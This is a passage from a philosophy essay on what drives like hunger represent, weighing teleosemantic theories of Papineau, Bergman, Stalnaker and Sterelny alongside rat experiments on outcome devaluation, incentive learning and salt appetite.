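|---|---|---|---|
| It eats and digests a nutritious pellet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It eats a nutritious pellet, but its stomach is faulty | Yes | Yes | No |
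| It eats a sweet pellet without calories | Yes, unless only real food counts | No | No |
| It receives food through a tube into its stomach | No | Yes | Yes |
| It finds nothing in an empty cage | No | No | No |

The hunger of the rat in the first row is fulfilled on all of these readings, and that of the rat in the last row on none. The three rats in between are borderline cases, rather like men with thinning hair. Unlike the men, though, they don't form a single scale, because the rat with the tube gets a later effect without the earlier one.

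Bergman's main argument for indeterminacy is based on philosophers' disagreement about what the content of the frog's state is, as well as how to explain it. Some want the content to make sense of the frog's behaviour, which favours flies or food. Others want it to match what the frog can tell apart, which favours small, dark, moving things. Bergman thinks the best explanation of this disagreement is that the state has several contents and each side is right about one of them.

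Philosophers also disagree about hunger. Matthen and Klein say that hunger is about eating, while Papineau's treatment of thirst suggests that hunger is for food in the body. But this disagreement is weaker evidence for indeterminacy than Bergman suggests, because philosophers can also disagree about questions that have a definite answer. They also don't disagree about every drive. They widely agree that someone can want sex without wanting children, even though both are useful effects of the desire.

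### What would be lost?

Bergman argues that we can accept several contents without losing any explanations. We can still mention flies to explain the frog's success and small, dark things to explain why it snaps at pellets. The same seems true of hunger. We can say that the rat pressed the lever because pressing led to eating, and that it lost weight because its food contained no nutrients. We can give both explanations without deciding which effect its hunger was really for.

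Papineau gives a similar reason for allowing a drive to have several contents. He thinks we describe what a state represents to track when the behaviour it prompts will lead to certain results, and we may be interested in more than one result. An experimenter who wants to know how long a rat will keep pressing may care whether it gets to eat, while a vet may care whether it absorbs any of the food.

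We lose a single answer to whether the rat's hunger was fulfilled. For the three rats in the middle of the table, we would have to say "fulfilled as a drive to eat" or "unfulfilled as a drive for nutrients". This may be no worse than saying that a man is bald on top. But if hunger's content also helps to determine what the rat's informational states represent, their content will be indeterminate too. When a rat has learned to press for sweet pellets, its learned disposition may be accurate if it represents that pressing leads to eating but inaccurate if it represents that pressing leads to nourishment, and nothing would settle which it represents.

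If a drive had several contents, the outcome view's case against its rivals would also be weaker. Hunger would still be for food in the body, as on the outcome view, but it could also be for eating, as on the behaviour view. The two views would then conflict only if one of them were taken to give hunger's only content.

### The same problem for the other two views

The behaviour view still faces the problem when it ends the chain at behaviour, because the same movement has several descriptions. When a frog catches a fly, it extends its tongue, strikes at the fly and catches it. If the frog misses, it has obeyed a command to strike but not a command to catch. Natural selection favoured the movement under all these descriptions, since frogs had to strike at prey to catch it and had to catch it to avoid starving.

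The rat's eating can also be described as moving its jaws, chewing a pellet or taking in food. On the best version of the behaviour view, chewing with an empty mouth doesn't satisfy the command to eat, so the command must mention something to be eaten. But then, as with the outcome view, the sweet pellet raises the question of whether only nutritious things count. A defender could say that the command is indefinite on this point, as many spoken commands are. "Eat something", for example, doesn't specify whether chewing gum will do.

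The reinforcement view also involves a chain of effects, since a pellet that rewards a hungry rat provides a taste, then something to swallow and later some nutrients. A story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how far a reward can be from the benefit that explains it. Pietroski imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy being in this state. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red of the sunrise or of some flowers. This happens to take them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and natural selection favours the mutation only for that reason.

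Pietroski thinks that the kimu want to see something red and may know nothing about snorf. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Price replies that a desire to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing the hill, and so makes more sense of the climb. But that desire makes their walk towards the flag very hard to understand.

If the sight of red is what rewards the kimu, then on the reinforcement view its desire is to see red, as Pietroski says. The outcome view can give the same result if it uses Neander's test. When a kimu reaches the hilltop, sees the sunrise and meets a snorf that has wandered uphill, nothing is wrong with its desire. By that test, the desire is therefore for seeing red rather than avoiding snorf, even though only avoiding snorf helped the kimu to survive. This makes it harder to say that the sweet pellet fooled the rat,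 because if the kimu can want to see red for its own sake, a rat can presumably want a sweet taste for its own sake. The difference may be that hungry rats also eat plenty of things that aren't sweet, so hunger in general can't be for sweetness.

Experiments can separate taste, swallowing and absorption to test which of them reinforces a rat's lever pressing. The design view can't be tested this way, because nobody can rerun the rat's evolution with one of them missing. But if taste and nutrients can each strengthen pressing without the other, then on the reinforcement view both the sweet pellet and the feeding tube give the rat what its hunger is for.

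## How drives and information about the world fix each other's content

A rat comes to a fork and turns left. The turn is evidence that it believes food is on the left if it is hungry, or water if it is thirsty. An observer who already knows where the rat believes food and water are can work out from the turn which drive is active. But an observer who knows neither the rat's drive nor its beliefs learns very little, because for anything the rat might want, some belief would explain the turn.

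Many philosophers think that the contents of drives and the contents of perceptions and beliefs depend on each other. A rat's perceptions and beliefs help it to get what it wants, so what they represent may depend on what its drives are for. The perceptions and beliefs that work with hunger might also help to determine which of hunger's many useful effects the drive is about.

### Two principles and a circle

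Success semantics is the theory that a belief's content, or truth condition, is whatever guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it combines with. Frank Ramsey proposed something like it in 1927, and later philosophers, including Whyte, developed it. If a belief makes a hungry rat turn left, and turning left is sure to get the rat food only if there is food on the left, then the belief is that there is food on the left.

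The matching principle for desires is that a desire's satisfaction condition is whatever is bound to result from actions based on it, if the beliefs behind those actions are true. If turning left is bound to get the rat food whenever its beliefs are true, its desire is for food.

Each principle is plausible, but the one for beliefs assumes that we know what desires are for, and the one for desires assumes that we know when beliefs are true. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau points out that both express the same thought, that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires behind them. Using only these two principles "is like trying to solve a single equation with two unknowns". For example, *x* + *y* = 10 rules out many pairs of numbers, but 3 and 7 satisfy it, and so do 4 and 6.

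Mutual dependence is not always a problem. Most actions rest on several beliefs at once. A rat presses a lever because it believes that the lever is in front of it and that pressing it brings food, and if either belief is false, the rat may go hungry. So the truth of one belief guarantees success only if the other is true too, and a principle meant to explain truth seems to assume it. Papineau therefore fixes the truth conditions of all an agent's beliefs together, as one solves simultaneous equations. This method works as long as the equations have only one solution.

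### Two drives and two sensory states

An animal might have two drives, D1 and D2, and two sensory states, S1 and S2. It comes to a fork that always has food on one side and water on the other, and its active drive and current sensory state together determine which way it turns. On reading A, D1 is for food and D2 is for water, while S1 represents food as on the left and water as on the right, and S2 represents the reverse. Reading B is the same but with food and water swapped throughout.

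| Drive and sensory state | Turn | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 with S1 | Left | It wants food and takes food to be on the left | It wants water and takes water to be on the left |
| D1 with S2 | Right | It wants food and takes food to be on the right | It wants water and takes water to be on the right |
| D2 with S1 | Right | It wants water and takes water to be on the right | It wants food and takes food to be on the right |
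| D2 with S2 | Left | It wants water and takes water to be on the left | It wants food and takes food to be on the left |

Both readings fit all four turns, but a mixture of the two does not. If D1 were for food but S1 meant that food was on the right, an animal with D1 and S1 would be turning away from the food it wanted. So anyone who changes the content assigned to the drives must also change the content assigned to the sensory states, and vice versa. But the interaction doesn't establish that either is about food or water. D1 could equally be for salt and D2 for shade, provided S1 means that salt is on the left and shade on the right. Papineau makes the general point that if one reading of an agent's beliefs and desires fits the principle that true beliefs lead to success, so does any reading that swaps the things they are about in the same way for both.

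The readings have different implications only after the animal has turned. Suppose D1 and S1 are active and there is food on the left. On reading A, the animal gets what it wanted, while on reading B, it was wrong about where the water was and its drive goes unfulfilled. Papineau draws a corresponding distinction between explaining why an agent acts, which involves what it wants and believes, and explaining why it gets what it wants, which also requires that its belief was true. The table lists only actions, so a theory must use something else to choose between the readings.

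A similar problem arises for language. *Lewis on Intentionality* (Stalnaker 2004) discusses David Lewis's proposal that words refer to whatever would make a speaker's whole theory come closest to being true. Hilary Putnam had argued that if words can refer to anything, some interpretation will make any consistent theory true, whatever the world is like. Lewis therefore required words to stand for reasonably natural properties. The same requirement might rule out a reading on which D1 is for food on weekdays and water at weekends. But it gives no reason to prefer reading A to reading B, since food and water seem about equally natural.

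### What could break the tie

On the outcome view, the animal's history decides between the two readings. If it inherited these dispositions because its ancestors got food when D1 was active and water when D2 was active, then D1 is for food and D2 is for water. Given S1, the animal turns left for food and right for water. These turns succeed only if food is on the left and water is on the right, so that is what S1 represents, and reading A is correct. The history of D1 alone would have been enough, because once D1's content is settled, the pattern of turns determines the rest.

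On the reinforcement view, what D1 is for depends on how the animal learns. An experimenter could let the animal turn left with D1 and S1 active, and arrange for it to find food on some occasions and water on others. If finding food makes it readier to turn left the next time it is in those states, and finding water doesn't, then D1 is for food. In success semantics, Whyte's definition of basic desires likewise says what some desires are for without mentioning beliefs. But if the four dispositions are innate and experience never changes them, this test can't break the tie.

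Papineau has a further objection to combining success semantics with reinforcement. People with true beliefs can still fail because they reason badly from them, so the principle for beliefs has to be restricted to actions that follow by valid inference. But valid inference is normally understood as inference that preserves truth, and truth is what the principle was supposed to explain. Papineau can say that the mechanism of inference has its own biological function, alongside those of beliefs and desires, just as the heart and lungs have separate functions that each can fulfil only if the other does. A theory that avoids biological functions needs another answer. The objection hardly matters for the animal at the fork, which barely reasons, but it does matter if the theory is meant to cover human beliefs as well as simple drives.

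We can also choose between the readings by first working out what the sensory states represent, then using that to determine what the drive is for. Suppose the smells at the fork produce S1 when food is on the left and water on the right, and S2 when they are the other way round. If a sensory state represents what it normally occurs with, reading A is again correct. D1 makes the animal turn left given S1 and right given S2, which is towards the food each time, so D1 is for food.

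These three ways of breaking the tie usually agree, but they can conflict. Suppose someone moves the animal to a laboratory and switches the smells, so that S1 occurs when water is on the left and food on the right. With D1 active, the animal follows S1 to the left and finds water. Its history implies that D1 is still for food and that S1 now misleads it. Reinforcement gives the same answer if only food would strengthen the animal's turns. But if S1's content depends on what it occurs with now, then S1 means that water is on the left and D1 has become a drive for water, which is hard to believe if the animal is starving. A defender of correlation can reply that only normal surroundings count, but then has to say which surroundings are normal without assuming that S1 was about food.

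Putnam objected to any attempt to break such ties. Applied here, his objection is that the statement that D1 evolved because it got food is just another piece of theory, so we could reinterpret its words too and take "food" to mean water. Lewis replied that a correct interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make a statement of the constraint true. Stalnaker finds this reply wholly persuasive, and it applies to the animal too. The correct interpretation of D1 depends on whether the animal's ancestors actually got food when D1 was active. The animal need not represent anything about its ancestors, and the theorist's words only have to succeed in describing them.

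### Food or stomach-filler

Reading A fits all four turns equally well if "food" is replaced throughout with "stomach-filler", meaning anything solid that keeps the stomach full. D1 is then for stomach-filler, and the content of S1 is that there is stomach-filler on the left and water on the right.

The food and stomach-filler readings are harder to choose between than readings A and B. Readings A and B disagree every time the animal reaches food, but the food and stomach-filler readings disagree only when it finds something filling that isn't food, such as sawdust. If that rarely happened to its ancestors, getting food and filling their stomachs went together, and natural selection favoured D1 for both effects. S1 will also have occurred with both. So history and correlation easily separate food from water, but separating food from stomach-filler takes some further principle, such as Neander's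 test of malfunction.

Reinforcement is a better way to decide between the two readings, because sawdust fills the stomach without nourishing the animal. An experimenter can put sawdust on the left and see whether the animal becomes more likely to turn left. But a full stomach and nourishment might each reinforce the turn to some degree, and then even this test would not rule out either reading.

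### Desires first, or both together

Papineau derives the content of beliefs from the content of desires, and not the reverse. In *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* (1998), he imagines an animal that wants to eat a fly in particular, much as a person might want chocolate and not just anything brown and soft. Some other state combines with this desire to make the animal shoot out its tongue. The action will satisfy the desire only if there is a fly within reach, so the other state represents that there is a fly within reach. If the desire had been for food of any kind, the same state would have represented that there is food within reach.

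Papineau also imagines super-brains, creatures that have beliefs but only one basic goal, which is to reproduce as successfully as possible. A super-brain might look for food, but only while it believed that food would help it reproduce. The purpose of its beliefs would be to guide it to that goal, and they would succeed or fail by whether they did so. People have other basic goals too. Papineau still drinks beer after learning that it does nothing for his reproductive success, so the purpose of his belief that the bar sells beer is to get him beer.

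Because the account starts with desires, what a belief represents can differ from what makes it useful. Papineau suggests that natural selection may have disposed people to believe that they will come through an unavoidable fight unhurt, since those who expect to be hurt tend to flinch. This belief is useful even when it is false. If its content were whatever condition made it advantageous, it would count as true in many cases where the person is about to be injured. Papineau replies that all beliefs have the normal purpose of helping to satisfy desires, and this one also has the special purpose of stopping people from flinching. Suppose Cuthbert Coward, his example, wants above all to avoid a scratch. If the belief leads Cuthbert to fight and he gets hurt, it has served its special purpose but not its normal one, so its content is still that he won't be hurt.

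The reply works only if we can say which purpose is normal. Papineau has a reasonable basis for doing so, since the special purposes exist only to stop some desires from leading people to act against their biological interests.

In *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, Jason Stanley describes a two-way account that Stalnaker set out in *Inquiry* (1984). In the part that looks forward to action, Stalnaker defines belief and desire together, as dispositions to act. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true, along with one's other beliefs. These are again the two principles of success semantics, and on their own they would not decide between readings A and B.

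The other part of the account concerns a belief's causes. To believe something is to be in a state that, under optimal conditions, one is in only if that thing is so, and because it is so. Stanley compares this to the way tree rings, under optimal conditions, indicate a tree's age. For Stalnaker, causal connections with the world give beliefs their determinate content, and the connection with action, through desire, makes them beliefs rather than some other kind of representation. Tree rings, by contrast, don't combine with any desire to guide action. For the animal at the fork, S1 would get its content partly from what causes it, and a correct reading of S1 and D1 would have to fit both those causes and the animal's turns.

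On this account, the contents of beliefs divide up the ways the world could be, and the form in which an animal represents them doesn't matter. S1 can therefore represent that food is on the left without resembling a sentence. The account also treats some apparently different contents as the same. Water is necessarily H2O, so no possible situation contains one without the other, and a drive for water is the same as a drive for H2O. Food and stomach-filler are still different contents, because there could be sawdust on the left, which would fill the stomach without being food.

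The two accounts differ most over states with unreliable causes. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau imagines someone who wants ice-cream and goes to the fridge for it, but who is so forgetful that their beliefs about its contents usually come from what it used to contain. He says the person still believes there is ice-cream in the fridge now, because that is the condition under which going there will satisfy the desire. Stalnaker can agree if optimal conditions include a good memory. But Stanley quotes Barry Loewer's requirement that theories like Stalnaker's specify such conditions without mentioning beliefs or meanings. Defining "optimal" as "such that the person's beliefs are true" would make the account circular again.

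Papineau avoids that difficulty, but he needs each desire to have one definite function, and hunger's function is hard to determine. Suppose that S1 occurs as readily for sawdust as for food, even when the animal can see and smell perfectly well. On a two-way account, this is some reason to think that S1 represents stomach-filler on the left, and so that D1 is for stomach-filler. On the one-way account, the animal may want food and easily mistake sawdust for it.

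Papineau gives a fairly modest reason for looking to selective history: it helps when a state's purpose is obscure. Some readers may find it odd to look to the past, since people attribute beliefs and desires mainly to explain and predict what someone will do next. Papineau answers that we could do without history if we knew all the present powers of our psychological states, but our knowledge of those powers is patchy. Information about what causes S1 might fill some of the same gaps, so this argument is a better reason to use history than to ignore everything else.

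### Several drives and one stock of information

S1 guides the animal at the fork under both drives, whereas the frog's prey signal only ever leads to one behaviour. If the animal had only D1, S1 would need to represent only that food was on the left. Because S1 also sends the animal right when D2 is active, an account of S1's content has to explain how both turns could succeed.

Drives constrain a state's content more tightly when the same fact helps with one drive and gets in the way of another. Suppose a monkey's visual state sends it towards a stream when it is thirsty and away from the stream when it wants to stay dry. "There is something drinkable there" explains why it approaches, but not why keeping away would help it to stay dry. "There is something wet there" explains why keeping away would help, but not why the monkey approaches when thirsty. "There is water there" explains both.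 Each further drive that uses the state can rule out contents that suited the others. But "there is something wet and drinkable there" could also explain both behaviours, so the drives narrow the choice without always leaving a single answer.

Flexible information also helps exclude the earliest effects of a drive from its content. In Papineau's example, a hungry person moves an arm, a spoon enters their mouth, food reaches their stomach, digestion follows, and eventually they may have children. They move their arm because they believe there is food on the spoon. If they believed the food was in a cupboard across the room, the same hunger would make them walk there. Papineau argues that these early effects come from the desire combined with particular beliefs, and that the desire itself is for a later result, one it is supposed to produce whatever the person believes. He then uses Neander's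 test to exclude digestion and everything after it, and concludes that hunger is for food in the stomach.

This doesn't directly rule out the urge to eat as what hunger is for, since the urge is the same whatever the person believes. But if hunger were for the urge, it would be fulfilled whatever the circumstances, and so would give no content to the beliefs that guide hungry people. A drive that works with information must therefore be for something that depends on how the world is.

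However, the argument doesn't settle whether hunger is about eating or about getting food into the stomach, because a hungry person normally ends up doing both, whether the food is on the spoon or in the cupboard.

A sceptic might also doubt that the animal at the fork has a shared stock of information. Its four turns could come from four separate reflexes, in which case S1 might mean only "food left" when D1 is active and only "water right" when D2 is active. An experimenter could test this by training the animal while D1 is active, so that a new sound comes to produce S1. If the sound later makes the animal turn right when D2 is active, without further training, the two drives probably use the same state. If the animal has to learn about the sound again for D2, the sceptic is probably right.

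### Papineau's change of mind

In the 1998 paper, Papineau complained that philosophers had paid too much attention to frogs. He suspected that they disagreed about what the frog's signal represents because there was no fact of the matter. He argued that a state has a definite content only if it belongs to a psychology of beliefs and desires. He contrasted people with "simpletons", creatures whose states each respond to a particular stimulus and lead to a particular behaviour, and he assumed that frogs were simpletons.

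In a note, he acknowledged that real frogs might be more complex. He had heard that they stop snapping once they have eaten enough flies, and only seem mindless in laboratories because experimenters feed them pellets that don't satisfy their hunger. He set this aside to keep the discussion simple. In *Is Representation Rife?*, he says the earlier paper suggested that a frog's signal would have a definite content if its snapping did depend on whether it was full, because the frog would then have a drive.

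He now rejects that suggestion for two reasons. First, behaviour can have an end without a drive, because Neander's test applies directly to the system that catches prey. Second, a drive isn't enough, since the frog's hunger would belong to the same overlapping systems as its signal.

A drive alone doesn't seem to be enough to fix content. If the frog's hunger simply switches snapping on and off, it shows when snapping is worthwhile. But a full frog has less need to catch flies, to fill its stomach and to obtain nutrients, so the switch doesn't favour any one of these over the others.

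Papineau now thinks that definite content requires an integrated system, in which the same informational states serve a range of drives. Such a system doesn't need consciousness or anything like language. Innate dispositions are enough, if combinations of drives and sensory states trigger them. The animal at the fork would therefore qualify, as long as its drives share S1 and S2, but a hungry frog would not. Bergman draws a similar line but bases it on inference. He argues that even a simple version of teleosemantics, which leaves the frog's signal indeterminate, can give determinate contents to states that take part in inferences.

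But Papineau admits in a note that the problem can return even in an integrated system. A belief about a possible sexual partner works with the desire for sex. If we treated the belief as part of a larger system whose job is conception, it would instead represent someone to conceive with. He responds that anyone who wants definite contents must insist that only a state's place in the system of beliefs and desires counts. This sounds more like a decision about how to assign contents than a discovery about what they are. The decision is less arbitrary when drives share information, because we then have a reason to treat the drives and their information as a single system, but we still don't have to ignore the larger systems they belong to.

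### What the apple-shaking primate cannot combine

Papineau's primate shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators, but it will not shake a tree to get apples to throw. In *Human Minds*, Papineau says the primate has the information that shaking produces apples and that throwing apples repels predators, but can't link these two pieces of information.

His own account of content suggests a slightly different description, because it holds that a disposition to do something when hungry represents that doing it will produce whatever hunger is for. Hunger is for food, so the disposition to shake trees represents that shaking them produces food. It doesn't represent apples as things one could throw. If this is right, the primate has one piece of information about getting food and another about driving off predators, rather than two pieces of information about apples that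 it fails to put together. Only an observer can see that apples figure in both.

The primate could overcome this by acquiring a desire for apples. Animals often come to want things that regularly lead to what they already want. An animal that always passes a certain landmark on its way to food, for example, will come to want to pass the landmark for its own sake. Similarly, hunger might give the primate a desire to have apples at hand, and its successes would then dispose it to shake trees whenever it had that desire. If the sight of a predator also triggered the desire, the primate would shake a tree when threatened, even if neither it nor its ancestors had done so before.

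Papineau adds that evolution could produce the same result without learning. Some ancestors might have evolved to want apples when predators appeared, because they threw apples at the predators. Others might have evolved to shake trees when they wanted apples, because they ate the apples. A descendant with both dispositions would shake trees to get apples to throw, although no ancestor had done so.

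In both versions, the disposition to shake trees comes to represent that shaking produces apples, because it now serves an intermediate desire for apples. The primate can use this information whether it wants to eat the apples or throw them, but only because hunger and danger trigger the same desire. If it later needed apples for a third purpose, it would not shake the tree unless that purpose also triggered the desire, whereas a person who knew that shaking trees brings down apples could use the fact straight away.

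## Whether a drive represents an outcome or only adjusts behaviour

On the sceptical view, a drive only changes how ready an animal is to make certain responses. Hunger makes the primate readier to shake trees, and also to search, chew and swallow. The animal gets fed because natural selection and learning have put suitable responses in place. A dial that makes a smoke alarm more sensitive changes when the alarm sounds, but the dial isn't about fire. The sceptic thinks hunger isn't about food for much the same reason.

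A sceptic can accept that hunger's function is to get food and still ask what we gain by calling that function its content. If hunger simply switches on a rat's lever pressing, we can explain the pressing without saying that the hunger represents anything. That explanation would not work if the rat pressed because it expected food and wanted it. Psychologists have tested which explanation is right by changing what a rat needs after it has learned to press.

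### Sterelny on drives and preferences

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), the philosopher Kim Sterelny gives an evolutionary reason to think that drives are simple. Spurrett sets out the argument and replies to it in *The Natural History of Desire* (2015).

Sterelny starts with beliefs. The simplest control systems link one cue to one behaviour, as when a cockroach runs from a gust of air. This works well if the cues an animal can detect are reliable, but other animals may exploit them. Some predators copy the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that approach. An animal in such surroundings does better if it combines several cues and can use the result to guide more than one behaviour. Sterelny thinks belief-like states developed in this way.

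He denies that motivation was under the same pressure. The parts of an animal's body all depend on its survival, so none benefits from sending false signals to the others. The side effects of a water shortage can become a signal, which natural selection should make clearer over time. An animal with clear signals can respond to thirst by drinking, without representing drinks as a goal. If it is also hungry, a built-in ranking of drives can determine which need comes first.

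Sterelny contrasts drives with preferences, which represent goals in the outside world and let an animal work out how to reach them. Preferences have the advantage that an animal can learn new ones, rank them, and use them to meet needs its ancestors never had. But Sterelny thinks that only humans, and perhaps a few other species, have preferences, and that even humans often rely on simpler controls.

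Spurrett replies that signals inside the body can be unclear even without deception. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors that function to detect digestible sugar, so a sweet pellet without calories can fool a rat. Temperature is also hard to track. On a person's nose, receptors for cold outnumber those for warmth by about eight to one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors, so the brain has to combine many uneven signals. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) adds that the interests inside a body can conflict after all. Genes in the same individual can compete, and organisms living in the body may manipulate its signals.

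Even a perfectly clear signal of need would often leave an animal with a choice. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer, and a dehydrated one can drink or eat moist food. Each option has different drawbacks and dangers, and a fixed ranking of drives deals with these badly. Spurrett concludes that many animals would do better to estimate how rewarding each action is likely to be.

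This is a good reason to expect animals to represent value, but it doesn't follow that their drives represent outcomes. On Spurrett's account, thirst might just change how an animal rates its options. The animal could then rate walking to the stream above staying where it is without representing drinking as its goal.

Sterelny argues that an animal can manage without reasoning about goals, but this doesn't show that drives lack content. If hunger is a clear signal, and natural selection improved it because it got animals fed, then it has a function, and on a teleosemantic theory a function can give it content. Whether something simpler than reasoning about goals counts as representing an outcome is still in dispute.

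### When food becomes repulsive

If a rat presses a lever because it wants the food that pressing brings, it should press less once the food has become repulsive. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments on this question. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press for sucrose pellets, then repeatedly injected them with lithium chloride after they ate the pellets, which made them ill. The rats ate fewer pellets and pressed less in a later test.

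The test delivered no pellets, a procedure psychologists call testing in extinction, so the rat had to rely on what it already knew. If it had received pellets, it could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty.

Balleine and Dickinson (1991) tested whether one bout of illness is enough to make a rat press less for sucrose, because sucrose becomes a sign that illness will follow, or whether the rat must first taste the sucrose again and find it disgusting. They trained thirsty rats to press for sucrose in a single session, then injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. They gave the injection either immediately or after a delay, so that only the immediate injection would turn the rats against the sucrose. Some of the rats tasted sucrose again before the test, and the immediate injection reduced pressing only in those rats.

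To reach the sucrose, the rats also had to push open a panel in front of the food tray. They did this less after immediate illness, whether or not they had tasted the sucrose again. So a rat that hadn't tasted it again would keep pressing the lever as if sucrose were still good, but was reluctant to collect it.

Anthony Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily, which Steven Byrnes retells in a blog post, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the melons on the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth.

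### Moving rats between hunger and satiety

Balleine (1992) changed the rats' hunger instead of the food. Some rats learned to press for an unfamiliar food while hungry, and others while full. Balleine then swapped their states and tested them without any food.

| State during training | State during the test | Lever pressing | Entries to the food tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Full | Frequent | Few |
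| Full | Hungry | Slow | Frequent |

Balleine tested these rats in a state in which they had never eaten the food. Their tray entries matched their current needs, but their pressing still matched the state they had learned in. Rats that had eaten the food in the new state before the test also adjusted their pressing, an example of incentive learning.

Dickinson and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found the same thing when they moved rats from hunger to a less hungry state. Only rats that had eaten the pellets in that state pressed less. The size of the effect depended on how much training the rats had received, which makes sense if pressing gradually becomes a habit. Someone who has walked to a shelf for sweets often enough may go there without thinking of them, and would then go even if they no longer wanted any.

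Other evidence suggests that how far an action is from the food matters, rather than whether the action is pressing a lever. For their 2005 paper, Balleine and colleagues fixed the tray's panel open and trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and half did the reverse. After training with water, the rats worked for a 20% sucrose solution for 30 minutes. Eight received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight six hours later.

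Before the injections, the two groups had worked for the sucrose at similar rates. The rats that would be injected immediately performed the first action 5.8 times per minute and the second 6.9 times, compared with 5.5 and 6.5 in the other group. The next day, without sucrose, the groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second much less than the others.

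In a second experiment, all 16 rats became ill after the sucrose. Then, in a cage with no lever or chain, half tasted sucrose again and half received water. In the test, the rats that had tasted sucrose again performed the first action less often than the others, but the groups didn't differ on the second action.

Distance from the food may also explain a conflicting result. Rescorla found that rats reduced an action after the food it earned was paired with illness just once, even though they hadn't tasted the food again. His rats could reach the food without pushing a panel, so the action he measured came closer to eating. When Balleine and others removed the panel from their apparatus, lever pressing also responded directly to changes in hunger.

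Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, explain the pattern with two proposed processes. In the Pavlovian process, an animal associates a sight or sound with food, and its current need immediately affects how strongly that cue moves it to act. In the instrumental process, the animal relies on what it knows an action produces and the value it has learned to give that outcome. Hunger changes that value only once the animal has eaten the food while hungry. Actions near the food depend more on cues, so they adjust to a change in hunger at once.

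Balleine and colleagues also consider a single-process explanation. The rat may link the later action to the sucrose's most noticeable features, which illness makes repulsive immediately, and the earlier action to fainter features, which become repulsive only when the rat tastes the sucrose again. But experiments that damaged parts of the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, support the two-process account. After damage to the shell, cues no longer influenced rats' actions, but the rats still adjusted when a food lost its value. After damage to the core, cues still influenced their actions, but the rats no longer adjusted to the loss of value.

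### Attraction to a cue for disgusting salt

Rats in another experiment responded to a new need before they had a chance to learn what would satisfy it. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) implanted tubes in 12 rats to squirt liquid into their mouths. One metal lever emerged from the wall with a sound and signalled a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. Another lever signalled a sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of them. They learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to retreat from the salt lever, sometimes as far as the opposite wall.

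After at least 50 pairings of levers and liquids, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that gave them a strong appetite for salt for the first time. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, grasped it, and sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any previous day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase, and they still ignored the lever that signalled nothing.

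Later that day, the rats tasted the salt solution again and mostly responded with the tongue movements and paw licking that rats show towards pleasant tastes. Once their sodium levels had recovered, they became much less attracted to the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the solution since the day of the test.

The rats couldn't have learned from experience that salt would now be good, because they had always found the strong solution unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the lever revived a memory of how the solution tasted, and that the rat's current state then gave that taste a positive value. In the model they use, the brain takes the learned value of a cue and adds the logarithm of a number κ (kappa), which reflects the animal's bodily state. If the state hasn't changed since training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value stays the same. A strong salt appetite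 makes κ much larger. If the learned value were −2 and the logarithm of κ were 3, for example, the total would be 1 and the rat would approach the lever.

If κ had boosted every cue equally, the third lever would have become attractive too. κ must therefore affect cues differently, depending on what they lead the rat to expect.

### How the results fit together

An inborn response to salt that rats lack for other foods can't be the whole explanation, because in earlier studies that Robinson and Berridge cite, salt-deprived rats failed to perform actions that had produced salt until they had tasted it while deprived. Robinson and Berridge think their own rats behaved differently because they had a distinctive cue for salt. This agrees with the two-process account, since their rats needed only to perceive the salt lever as a cue, whereas rats in the other experiments had to operate the levers.

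Byrnes puts more weight on timing. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as soon as it withdrew, but in the incentive-learning experiments a rat had to press, walk to the tray and open the flap. Byrnes proposes that the brain makes specific predictions, such as that a salty taste is imminent, and a general prediction of how well things will go. Inborn circuits can respond to a specific prediction according to the body's needs, but such predictions fade quickly with delay or distraction. The general prediction covers a longer period, but it depends on what has been good in the past.

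The two explanations are hard to separate because a cue for food usually comes shortly before the food. A long delay between the salt lever and the salt would help separate them. If salt-deprived rats still approached the lever at once, that would favour the distinction between cues and actions over Byrnes's emphasis on timing.

Byrnes also describes a simplified version of an experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas (1983). A cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the door to the salt water while the other door opened by itself, and for the rest it was the other way round. The experimenters then induced a salt appetite and tested the rats with the doors shut and the lever disconnected. Rats that had pressed for plain water pressed as often as those that had pressed for salt water. But the salt appetite made both groups press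 more, and more still if they had received plenty of salt water during training.

Byrnes thinks the cage itself led the rats to expect salt, which made them eager to do something, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do. On this account, the rats are a strong example for the sceptic about drives, because their appetite made them readier to press, but not because pressing had brought them what they needed.

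### What the results mean for each view

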